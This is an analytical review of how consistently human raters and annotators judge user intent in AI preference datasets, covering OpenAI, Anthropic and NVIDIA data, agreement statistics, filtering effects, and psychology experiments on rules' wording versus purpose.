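OpenAI's public Model Spec now describes how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), models should follow both the "letter and spirit" of instructions from a higher authority when instructions conflict. OpenAI includes lists of considerations and worked examples to help people and models apply the document consistently in gray areas, but it does not appear to have published any measure of how consistently people do so.

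The closest attempt is a set of 596 test prompts that Guo and Wolfe (2026) built for *Introducing Model Spec Evals* to check whether OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. Each prompt comes with a short scoring rule. In one example, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Under the rule, only a single haiku complies. A person thinking about what the user needed might well prefer three, so the rule decides in advance something that InstructGPT's raters would have had to judge for themselves.

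To check the scoring rules, people labeled sample responses as compliant or not. Whenever a label differed from the rule's result, someone reviewed whether the rule, the AI grader or the human label was wrong. Guo and Wolfe do not report the share of human labels that were wrong, which would be a fairly direct measure of how well people apply written guidance. The AI grader, a version of GPT-5, then scores the models by itself, so human judgment enters mainly when people write and check the rules. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, makes a related complaint in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that outsiders often cannot tell whether a behavior described in a company's public guidance has a matching test.

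OpenAI has published agreement rates for other groups. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether responses to users in serious distress were desirable. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional work, experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 members of the public ranked four responses to a prompt, and an AI model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec.

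Two papers from outside OpenAI help show what is normal. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, puts the usual rate of agreement between people at 60% to 75%. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports.

| Who rated | What they judged | Raw agreement |
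| --- | --- | --- |
| Screened contractors, Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to customers' prompts | 72.6% |
| Unscreened contractors, Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to customers' prompts | 77.3% |
| Clinicians, OpenAI | Responses to users in distress | 71–77% |
| Professionals, *GDPval* | Pieces of professional work | 71% |
| Experts, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports | 71.4% |
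| Annotators, *TaP* | Pairs of model responses | Nearly 80% |
| Members of the public and an AI model, OpenAI | Four responses to one prompt | About 80% |

None of these OpenAI publications gives an agreement rate for contractor raters applying an intent rule. It is less clear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta has published one. The 80% in the last row, which is the easiest to mistake for such a rate, measures how far the public's preferences agree with OpenAI's Model Spec as one AI model interprets it. Participants ranked responses by their own preferences and did not review the document.

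InstructGPT's agreement rates look ordinary beside the others. Clinicians and experienced professionals agreed about as often as OpenAI's contractors, even though the professionals spent an average of 109 minutes assessing a model's work the first time they graded a task. Both groups' agreement was well below 100%, but they were also judging harder work. Agreement also varied by subject among the experts who judged research reports. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.37 on daily life, the category closest to everyday chatbot requests.

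*GDPval* also came close to testing intent. OpenAI rewrote the tasks with less context, cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, so that the model had to figure out what the client wanted. Professionals graded the results, and GPT-5 did worse than on the full prompts. OpenAI reported the model's performance on this version, but not whether the graders agreed on what the shorter prompts meant.

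## Disagreement in open preference datasets from Anthropic and NVIDIA

Anthropic and NVIDIA have released large sets of human preference comparisons, so outside researchers can examine the raters' choices. Raters often disagree because a prompt has two reasonable readings or because they prefer different styles, and an agreement rate doesn't distinguish these cases from a rater ignoring the guidance. NVIDIA calculated its highest agreement figures after removing the sharpest disagreements from the data.

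### Anthropic's undefined "helpful"

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. A crowdworker asked a model for help with any text-based task, saw two responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one to continue the conversation. In separate conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. Anthropic hoped this varied data would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

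The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers on the crowdwork site MTurk, who accounted for about 80% of the data, and chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, not by whether they agreed with the researchers.

When Bai and colleagues later checked about 320 comparisons, they chose the same response as the raters about 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.26. With a sample this small, the true rate could be between about 58% and 68%. They called the agreement poor compared with OpenAI's rates. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model predicted raters' choices several percentage points less accurately on it than on the full test set.

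The 63% agreement rate is weak evidence of how well raters judge intent. Anthropic's raters wrote the requests themselves, whereas InstructGPT's raters mostly judged prompts written by other people. In the helpfulness conversations, the rater knew what the request meant and the researcher had to guess, so some of the mismatches may have occurred because the researcher misread the request. The test set also included the conversations about harm, and Anthropic did not publish a separate rate for helpfulness.

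Anthropic's one firm rule for raters was that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only honest responses. Raters still often preferred responses with links that did not work. This is a fairly clear failure to apply the guidance, since clicking a link would have exposed the problem, but Bai and colleagues had not expected much fact-checking and do not report how often raters made this mistake. The raters seem to have rewarded responses that looked helpful, which is a different mistake from reading the user's request too literally.

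A year later, *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) made the rater's own taste the official standard. Lambert defines "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful" and asks raters to think about which response they would prefer to get back. He drew partly on InstructGPT's guidelines but left out the line about answering the question users meant to ask. If a user wants to visit Sydney in summer and asks what to pack for July, one rater might prefer a packing list and another a correction about the seasons. Both are right under Lambert's instructions, but the first has made a mistake under OpenAI's. The same agreement rate could therefore reflect differences in taste in one project and failure to apply guidance in the other.

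### Audits of Anthropic's data

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the conversations marked as the less harmful of a pair in Anthropic's dataset. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the model was harmless only because it had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful.

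The raters did not necessarily choose badly, because they had to pick between two responses and often both were bad. Chehbouni and colleagues put more of the blame on the forced choice and on Anthropic's decision not to define harm. When told to provoke harm, some raters asked about violent crime, while one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup.

Other audits use AI models to look for wrong labels. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all of Anthropic's labels and found that it disagreed with 25% of them, compared with 20% for OpenAI's Reddit summaries. Reversing those labels improved the models later trained on the data, so many of the labels were probably wrong. But a reward model will also disagree with a rater whose taste is merely unusual.

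For *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), researchers reversed some labels at random and trained reward models on the result. The models' predictions fell toward 50% faster on Anthropic's data than on most of the other datasets, which suggests that it contained more noise to begin with. The responses within each pair were also more alike, so some of that noise may come from close calls. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) cleaned the dataset and removed 2,368 training pairs, only about 3% of those sorted, as "vague", meaning that the two responses were about equally good.

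In the most recent audit, *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much showing a language model one labeled example changed its prediction for a similar one. They used this measure to pick out suspicious labels, then had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge them. Gemini was 2.2 times as likely to find an error in a suspicious label as in one picked at random. Repairing or removing the suspicious training labels improved accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 points overall.

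None of these audits can show how many of the errors came from literal readings, because the dataset contains the raters' choices but not their reasons.

### Why raters choose different responses

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four of 189 raters from the recruitment site Prolific. HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five of roughly 1,000 raters hired through Scale AI. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that each rater preferred the response they scored higher.

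A pair of responses counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. By this measure, raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The disagreement was severe, with strong preferences on both sides, on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table gives each cause's share of the diverging pairs. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

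| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
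| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The first row is the most relevant to intent. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). Response 1 played a talking server and described itself as robust and scalable. Response 2 agreed to pretend, showed the text "postgres=#", which PostgreSQL displays when waiting for a command, and asked what to do next.

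Both responses fit the prompt's wording. A programmer who wanted to practice database commands would need something like Response 2, and someone writing a funny sketch might prefer Response 1. Raters instructed to judge intent are supposed to choose the response that serves the user's purpose, but they can't determine that purpose from the prompt, so two raters can both follow the instruction and still disagree.

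Underspecified prompts like this one account for about 8% of all MultiPref pairs (20% of 39%) and about 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs (22% of 24%). The user's purpose is unclear in these prompts, so the figures don't estimate how often intent and literal wording conflict. They also leave out ambiguous prompts that raters happened to read the same way.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. They inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters. When three of them independently labeled 50 more pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes, measured by kappa, was only 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

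Whether a preference counts as a mistake also depends on the guidance. Zhang and colleagues treat disagreement about length as a matter of taste. But in separate instructions for choosing between HelpSteer2 responses, NVIDIA told raters to penalize unnecessary length and to prefer the shorter of two responses that were otherwise tied. A rater who rewarded padding would not be following those instructions, even if they sincerely preferred the longer response.

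AI judges' verdicts largely don't reflect this disagreement. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging MultiPref pairs, about as often as in pairs where raters clearly agreed (73.1%). On a separate set of ambiguous prompts, it scored responses that covered several readings 8.48 out of 10 on average, and responses that asked for clarification 6.94. A developer who replaces raters with such a judge may therefore train a model not to ask for clarification, even where guidelines like InstructGPT's reward it.

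### How NVIDIA's filtering raises agreement

Zhang and colleagues had access to every HelpSteer2 rating, but NVIDIA left out pairs with high disagreement from the public release, which reduced it to about 10,000 pairs. Agreement rates calculated from the public data will therefore overstate how often raters agreed on the whole set.

NVIDIA's guidance came close to asking raters to judge intent. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters gave a response the top helpfulness score if it was "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". They scored correctness separately, by whether the response was accurate and did what the prompt requested. A response that met the request but missed its purpose could therefore score well on correctness and poorly on helpfulness, but the two scores had a correlation of 0.94. Raters may have merged the two questions, or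 few responses may have warranted different scores.

NVIDIA reports weighted kappa, which penalizes large gaps between ratings more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap observed ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

Weighted kappa counts a one-point gap as 1 and a four-point gap as 16. This is sensible for scores, but it makes the figures hard to compare with the ordinary kappas for OpenAI's raters. It can also hide disagreement about which response is better. If one rater marks Response 1 as slightly better and another marks Response 2 as slightly better, weighted kappa counts this as a small disagreement.

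Weighted kappa for helpfulness in NVIDIA's data began at 0.465. At least three raters scored each response, and NVIDIA added two more if the first three differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, so about one in five must have started with a disagreement that large. NVIDIA then kept only the three ratings closest to each other. It also clarified the guidelines, reviewed the ratings and removed raters who often disagreed with others. These steps raised kappa to 0.706. Dropping the pairs on which raters still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total, raised it to 0.791. In total, NVIDIA discarded about half the ratings it collected.

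Keeping only the three closest ratings can create agreement where there was none. If five people choose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three of them must choose the same one. Keeping only those three gives 100% agreement, even though nobody read the responses. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's scales, which have more options, but it still raises measured agreement.

NVIDIA also asked the raters which of the two responses they preferred, on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw choices. It rose to 0.843 after similar filtering, and to 0.878 once they removed the 22% of pairs whose remaining ratings averaged to a tie. Suppose five raters gave −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The filter would keep only the last three, so the recorded preference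 would favor Response 2 and wouldn't show that two raters preferred Response 1.

Pairs where a prompt's literal wording conflicts with the user's intent may be among the most likely to be filtered out. NVIDIA's preference guidelines rank instruction following above correctness. They count implicit requirements as instructions but put pushing back on a false premise under correctness. In the Sydney example, a rater who applies this ranking strictly could mark the packing list "much better" because it does what the user asked. Another could decide that the user really wanted help planning a summer trip and mark the correction "much better". The filter deletes the pair if three raters split this way. With five raters, at least three must be on the same side, and the pair looks unanimous.

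Filtering for agreement also leaves in any mistake raters share. Song and colleagues searched HelpSteer2's public training data for suspicious-looking responses with the top helpfulness score. They paired these with similar responses that had scored poorly and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether both had the same flaw. The model found a shared flaw in 18 of 70 pairs, against 4 of 70 in a comparison group. The flaws included invented citations, wrong dates and ignored formatting instructions. Song and colleagues suggest raters may have rewarded fluent, well-formatted answers. These numbers are small and depend on one AI model's judgments, but they show how several raters can agree on a score that the guidelines do not support.

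For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the 2025 successor, NVIDIA collected preferences on 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 after filtering, ranging from 0.857 for multilingual tasks to 0.897 for coding. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering, but give no pre-filtering figure that would separate these causes.

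Raters at two vendors used the same rating scale differently. Scale AI's raters most often marked one response as clearly better, while raters at Translated, which handled the multilingual tasks, more often chose "slightly better". NVIDIA suspects that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments, though the prompts also differed.

### The same raters in two formats

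Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the form of the question changes raters' answers. They used 720 response pairs from Anthropic's dataset, half from the helpfulness conversations and half from those about harm. Thirty-three computer science graduate students judged the pairs twice, once by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better one, with two students judging each pair. The researchers trained the students for an hour but deliberately left "quality" undefined.

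Neither format produced clearly better agreement. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the separate scores and 0.43 for the preferences. It rose to 0.70 and 0.72 after the researchers removed the items on which the two students differed by three points or more, which were about a tenth of the total.

| Weighted kappa | Before filtering | After filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | 0.465 | 0.791 |
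| HelpSteer2, preferences | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3, preferences | Not reported | 0.890 |
| Students, separate scores | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Students, preferences | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Before filtering, students with vague instructions agreed with each other about as well as NVIDIA's paid raters with long guidelines. This isn't a fair test of the guidelines, since the responses came from different models and kappa depends on how much the responses vary in quality. But it suggests that much of the gap between a kappa near 0.45 and one near 0.9 comes from how researchers process the ratings after collecting them.

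The students were not very consistent with themselves. Their scores implied the same preference as their direct choice only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, but the students favored opposite responses about 12% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of judgments was 0.55. The equivalent correlation in HelpSteer2 was 0.90, but NVIDIA's raters gave both judgments in the same sitting, and NVIDIA averaged and filtered the judgments first.

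Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the items on which students strongly disagreed were mostly different in the two formats. The overlap between the two lists was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.11 for unrelated lists. They conclude that disagreement depends more on task design than on the items. That may be too strong, because they did not have students repeat the same format. With only two people per item, ordinary inconsistency could also have changed which items were on each list.

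If they are right, though, a company could not find its ambiguous prompts just by listing those raters disagree on. Some raters would also switch between reading the same request literally and reading it for intent when the rating form changes.

### Ambiguity and failure to apply guidance

Kraus and Kroll call disagreement noise when it comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and signal when it comes from real ambiguity or personal judgment. They suggest running a small pilot to check whether clarifying the task resolves the disagreement. By this test, disagreement over the dead links in Anthropic's data would be noise, because an instruction to click every link would resolve it. Disagreement over the PostgreSQL prompt would be mostly signal, because no guideline can supply the purpose that the user left out. The Sydney request has a clear purpose, so disagreement over it would probably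 be noise, which NVIDIA could reduce by stating whether correcting a false premise takes priority over following the request.

NVIDIA's work on HelpSteer2 came close to testing whether guidance on judging intent makes raters more consistent. NVIDIA clarified how to score helpfulness when a prompt's instructions were unclear. But it was also removing ratings and raters, so the rise in agreement from 0.465 to 0.706 does not show how much the clarifications helped.

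NVIDIA says that a large disagreement between HelpSteer3 raters suggests either that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. The first is ambiguity and the second is a failure to apply guidance, but NVIDIA removed both kinds of pair from the data without separating them.

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, raters could tick a box if a response should have addressed a false premise, mistake or ambiguity in the prompt but didn't. A rater who ticked the box for only one response and still preferred that response had noticed the problem and chosen the answer that ignored it. The rater may have had a good reason, such as a serious error in the other response. Still, a count of these cases from before the filtering would be a useful estimate of how often raters see what a user needs and choose the literal answer anyway, but NVIDIA does not appear to have published one.

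## Studies that ask annotators to label intent directly

Preference datasets don't record raters' reasons, but other studies ask people about intent directly. In the best comparison available, the same workers agreed much less about why a speaker gave a reply than about what kind of reply it was. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent disagreement, since two legally trained annotators disagreed on a third of the court passages they read.

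### What a witness did and why

In *Did they answer?*, Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2021) asked 68 MTurk workers, paid about $8 an hour, to read politicians' questions in transcripts of 20 U.S. congressional hearings and label how witnesses replied. The first label, the conversation act, recorded whether the witness answered the question, shifted to a different or narrower one, or said that they couldn't answer.

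For the second label, workers judged the intent behind the act, which depended mainly on whether they thought the witness was sincere. A witness who shifts the question may be correcting a false assumption or dodging. One who says they can't answer may be honest or lying. One who answers may be replying directly or adding material to sway opinion.

In one hearing, Representative Eliot Engel asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about the company's algorithms and people interested in violence. Zuckerberg replied, "Sorry. Could you repeat that?" Two workers labeled this "can't answer", but one thought he honestly needed to hear the question again, and the other thought he was lying to gain time.

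Across 1,000 questions and replies, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.652 for the act and 0.376 for the intent. The combined label, which counts as a match only if both parts match, had an alpha of 0.494. The same annotators labeled both act and intent for the same replies, so differences in annotators or material can't explain the gap between the two.

The wording of a reply helped indicate what kind of reply it was, but not whether workers thought the witness was honest or lying. The terms most typical of a "can't answer" reply were "I", "not" and a question mark in both cases. Workers had to judge intent from something else, and they could draw opposite conclusions from the same words. When a witness named Koskinen said that his side had never refused to provide some emails, one worker wrote that he "answers" and another that he "evades the question".

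Political sympathy explains only a little of this, since workers who felt the same way about a witness agreed with each other only slightly more than the whole group did. Screening may explain some of the rest. To qualify, workers had to label the act correctly on clear examples, but for intent they only had to write an explanation that fit whatever label they had chosen. As with OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT, passing was weak evidence of how well a person judged intent.

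Ferracane and colleagues consider most of the disagreement genuine. They chose hearings because they expected people to interpret them differently. Workers disagreed on the combined label for 53.5% of the replies, even after the researchers dropped any label that only one worker had chosen. But hearings are an extreme case, because witnesses are more likely than chatbot users to have good reason to hide a motive. So the gap between 0.652 and 0.376 probably overstates how much harder it is to judge what a chatbot user wants than what the user typed.

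### Sorting prompts by what the user wants

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, studied prompts closer to those contractor raters see. They wrote 30 prompts for a chatbot, ten for each of three implied purposes: getting information, getting direction, and expressing a feeling or opinion. Under their rules, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" is direction-seeking, because the user wants help but doesn't explicitly ask for it. They had 51 people from Prolific match each prompt to one of the three purposes.

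Two annotators chose the same class 61% of the time on average. The three classes were used about equally, so annotators would match about 34% of the time by chance. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of 0.414.

That average combines very different prompts. On at least one, all 51 people chose the same class. On the most disputed prompt, the most popular class got 22 votes, or 43%. Depending on how the other 29 votes split, two people would have agreed on that prompt 33% to 38% of the time, about what guessing would produce. On the median prompt, 72% chose the most popular class, so a company that collected one label for it would have more than a one-in-four chance of getting a minority view.

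Some of this disagreement may come from missing guidance. Hota and Jokinen's rule for mixed prompts was to ask what a cooperative assistant should do first. A prompt such as "Why does this always happen to me?" counted as expressive unless the user clearly wanted a technical explanation. The annotators got only short definitions of the three classes and never saw this rule. Giving it to half of them would have shown how much a written rule about intent helps. Real prompts might also be harder to sort, since the researchers wrote these 30 to fit the classes.

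### Legal experts and graduate students

Lack of expertise may not fully explain disagreement about intent, because specialists also disagreed on a related task in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026). French courts often apply an article of the Civil Code without naming it, so a lawyer has to infer from the reasoning which rule the court used. Two legally trained members of the research team read 1,015 passages, each paired with an article, and judged whether the court had implicitly applied it. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.33.

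One of the two annotators was stricter, saying yes to 50% of the pairs while the other said yes to 67%. This difference would have produced 173 of their 339 disagreements even if both had ranked the passages in the same order, from least to most likely. Their instruction was a single question, "Is the article implicitly applied?", with a short list of possible answers. A clearer one might have prevented many of those 173 disagreements. A third expert settled the disputes and sided with the stricter annotator 73.5% of the time.

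In one disputed passage, a court said that a copy of a credit offer was only a "beginning of proof in writing". Article 1361 uses the same phrase, so one annotator concluded that the court was applying that article. The second annotator disagreed because consumer credit falls under a separate code with its own rules of proof, and the third expert agreed with the second. Despite their training, the two annotators gave different weight to the wording and the legal context.

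The team deliberately chose hard passages, keeping only pairs that OpenAI's o3 model had classified as implicit applications. The experts eventually rejected more than half of them. On a separate sample of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the same two annotators agreed on 98.

Two graduate students agreed much more closely on another task. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI judges can tell when a chatbot properly uses what a user has told it. For comparison, the students read the full dialogue for each of 200 responses and decided whether the response used the user's information correctly, gave it too little weight, or gave it too much. Their instructions defined each verdict and told them to ignore fluency and writing style. They agreed on 83.5% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.72.

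In one dialogue, a user choosing a gym says repeatedly that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy, then asks whether the girl could use the gym's nutrition station. A response that calls the station a good option for kids gives the allergy too little weight. In another, a user who rents out a vacation home with a strict no-refund policy asks whether to check a restaurant's cancellation terms. A response that brings up the user's rental policy gives that policy too much weight.

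The students caught 94.4% of the first type of error but only 56.3% of the second. Their overall agreement of 83.5% doesn't reflect this weakness, partly because half of the responses were correct and the students rarely flagged those. One flagged 4 of the 100 correct responses and the other flagged 7, so they agreed on at least 89 of them. Their agreement on the flawed responses was therefore between 70% and 78%. The detection rates also depend on the benchmark's answers. When the students later judged how much weight each piece of information deserved, their final answers matched the benchmark's 86.3% of the time.

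The first type of error is more relevant to literal reading. Calling the nutrition station a good option for kids answers the user's last question well, so anyone who judged by that question alone would accept it. The students almost never made this mistake, which is encouraging. But the user had stated the allergy outright, and the students knew they were checking for this kind of omission.

*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the split between literal and intent readings more directly. It describes an AI system that looks for the unstated need behind a question about people in a simulated town. Someone who asks "Where is Lin Wei?", for example, may want to know whether she is free to talk. Two computer science students sorted 25 of these questions into five types of need and agreed on 17 (kappa = 0.61). In three of the eight disagreements, one student stayed close to the wording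 and the other took the situation into account. One such question, "Can I ask Wang Jun for a favor right now?", could be about permission or about whether this is a good moment. Three cases are too few to estimate how often annotators disagree in this way.

### Why these kappas cannot be ranked

| Task | Annotators | What they had to work with | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
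| Witness's conversation act, Ferracane and colleagues | 68 crowdworkers | Question, reply and summary of the hearing | – | 0.652 |
| Witness's intent, Ferracane and colleagues | The same 68 | The same | – | 0.376 |
| Purpose of a prompt, Hota and Jokinen | 51 crowdworkers | One prompt and short definitions | 61% | 0.414 |
| Implicit use of a law, Floro and colleagues | 2 legal experts | Passage, article, full decision and a one-line question | 66.6% | 0.33 |
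| Use of personal information, Liu and colleagues | 2 graduate students | Full dialogue and defined verdicts | 83.5% | 0.72 |
| Type of unstated need, Li and colleagues | 2 graduate students | One question and definitions of five types | 68% | 0.61 |

The students judging personal information had the full context and clear definitions, which probably helped. But the table can't show that they were better judges of intent than the lawyers, because the items differed in difficulty and kappa depends on the categories offered. The students who sorted AURA's questions had almost the same raw agreement as the lawyers but nearly twice the kappa, because they chose among five categories instead of two.

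The mix of answers affects kappa just as much. On the 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, one lawyer said no every time and the other said no 98 times. Their kappa was zero because one answer dominated, yet they had a kappa of 0.33 on passages where they disagreed far more often.

Agreement can also change when the items stay the same. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) varied how much of the earlier conversation crowdworkers could see when judging the same replies from 40 conversations about movies. Kappa for relevance rose from 0.53 with no earlier conversation to 0.70 with all of it. Kappa for usefulness rose from 0.64 to 0.68 with part of the conversation, then fell to 0.56 with all of it. The workers judging usefulness could also see the user's next message, which often showed what the user thought of the reply.

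Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation also rated more of the replies relevant, probably because they had seen nothing that made the replies look irrelevant. InstructGPT's raters, who lacked context too, may have been similarly lenient.

### When an overall preference misses intent

Li and colleagues also tested whether people prefer answers that address an unstated need. They compared AURA with a simpler system that could look up the same facts but did not first infer what the user wanted. An AI judge scored answers to 100 questions from 0 to 1 on whether they covered the unstated need. AURA averaged 0.80, and the simpler system averaged 0.73.

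Eight volunteers then rated both systems' answers to 50 of the questions on four scales from 1 to 5. They could see the true state of the town, including hidden facts such as whether Lin Wei was busy, but not the researchers' note of what the user really wanted to know. AURA scored 3.49 for helpfulness against 3.37 for the simpler system, and slightly higher on awareness of the environment and believability, but none of these differences was statistically significant. AURA scored significantly lower on factual accuracy, 3.65 against 3.93, and no volunteer rated it higher than the simpler system on that scale.

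AURA's answers were nearly twice as long, and in their comments the volunteers criticized elaboration the user had not requested, but did not object to AURA addressing the unstated need. The test was too weak to show that people don't care about such needs. The two systems differed by only 0.07 in coverage, so even if volunteers had given a full extra point to every answer that covered the need, AURA's average would have risen by only about 0.07 points relative to the other system's. Eight people rating 50 questions could easily miss an effect of that size.

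An overall preference combines many judgments, so it can hide what a rater thinks about intent. Suppose one answer to "Where is Lin Wei?" says that she is in the café, and a second adds that she is busy, guesses at her mood, and suggests two better times to visit. A rater may realize that the user wants to talk to her and still prefer the first answer because the second is full of guesses. If the company records only the preference, the rater will seem to have read the question literally. The same rater would pick the second answer if asked which one tells the user whether Lin Wei is free.

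A rater might also make the opposite mistake, preferring the second answer because it is longer and more detailed, without considering why the user is asking. The company would then record a choice that appears to follow its guidance on intent.

A separate question about intent helps only if it actually measures intent. In a second experiment, Hota and Jokinen had 84 people rate chatbot responses for quality and for relevance, which was meant to capture intent. Responses scored higher on both measures when the researchers had told the model which type of purpose lay behind the prompt, but relevance did not consistently show the larger gain. On direction-seeking prompts, quality rose by 0.40 points and relevance by 0.25.

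The instructions may be partly responsible. Raters had to consider how well a response matched "the intent of the prompt", then whether the information was "directly related to the question asked". A rater who followed the second part could judge relevance literally. A clear question about intent would not guarantee agreement, as the congressional hearings show, but the answers would reveal where raters disagree.

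### Why there is still no rate for contractors

Paid crowdworkers labeled the hearings, so they are the closest match to contractor raters. But they had no rule to put intent above wording, and both "direct answer" and "dodge" are judgments about intent, so neither label would show that a worker had read literally. Similarly, in the prompt-sorting study, someone who took the laptop complaint at face value might class it as expressive, but so might someone who thought the user wanted sympathy.

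None of the lawyers, graduate students or AURA volunteers were contractors. The volunteers also had no instruction to favor answers that met an unstated need, so those who preferred the plainer answer did not violate any guidance.

To measure how often contractors follow guidance to put intent first, researchers would have to give them that guidance and cases where the user's intent conflicts with the literal wording, then ask both which response is better and what the user wanted. A contractor who names the right purpose but picks the literal response understood the user but didn't apply the guidance. If the contractor names the wrong purpose, they misread the user, and repeating the rule would probably not help.

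## Experiments that set a rule's wording against its purpose, with and without time pressure

Nobody seems to have tested contractor raters on cases where a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, but psychologists have tested students and online participants on such cases, using everyday rules. They state a rule and its purpose, then describe an act that violates the wording but not the purpose, or the reverse. In the most relevant experiment, time pressure made people less literal. About 55% of verdicts on such acts followed the rule's wording when people had four seconds to answer, compared with about 70% when they had to wait before answering.

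In experiments on the word "some", people who are rushed or distracted do take the word more literally, as expected. The difference between these results and those of the other experiments may depend on whether people already know the purpose behind the words or have to work it out. Raters face both situations, so neither group of experiments is enough to predict what a hurried rater will do.

### Four versions of one case

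*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) illustrates the usual design with a rule against shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty boots violates both the rule's wording and its purpose, and a barefoot visitor with clean feet violates neither. Wording and purpose conflict when a visitor wears brand-new shoes, which violates only the wording, or walks in barefoot with very dirty feet, which violates only the purpose.

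The first two versions check attention, because the verdict should be the same on either reading. The other two are conflict cases. Someone who reads the rule literally will say that the new shoes break it and the dirty feet don't, while someone who judges by purpose will say the opposite. Researchers need both conflict cases because some people are quick to see violations everywhere. These people would look literal on the new shoes and purpose-minded on the dirty feet, and averaging the two cancels out that tendency.

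### Verdicts within four seconds

Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) report six experiments of this type in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*. For the fourth, they recruited 450 people through Prolific, of whom 359 passed an attention check. All eight rules had benign purposes. Each case had three statements, shown on separate screens for five seconds each. In one case, a friend's shoes had dirtied Mary's carpets, so Mary banned shoes "to keep her house clean", and then a visitor arrived. Participants answered yes or no to whether the visitor had violated the rule. One group had to answer within four seconds, and the other had to wait 15 seconds before submitting an answer.

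| What the person broke | Example | Called a violation after the delay | Called a violation within four seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording and purpose | Dirty boots | 96% | 94% |
| Wording only | Brand-new shoes | 67% | 52% |
| Purpose only | Bare, very dirty feet | 26% | 43% |
| Neither | Bare, clean feet | 6% | 7% |

Participants gave literal verdicts more often after a delay than under time pressure, averaging about 70% compared with about 55%. In the wording-only cases, the rate was 67% after the delay and 52% under time pressure. In the purpose-only cases, where the literal answer is no, it was 74% after the delay and 57% under time pressure. The difference remained when Flanagan and colleagues excluded people who had missed the four-second limit or written gibberish when asked for a reason.

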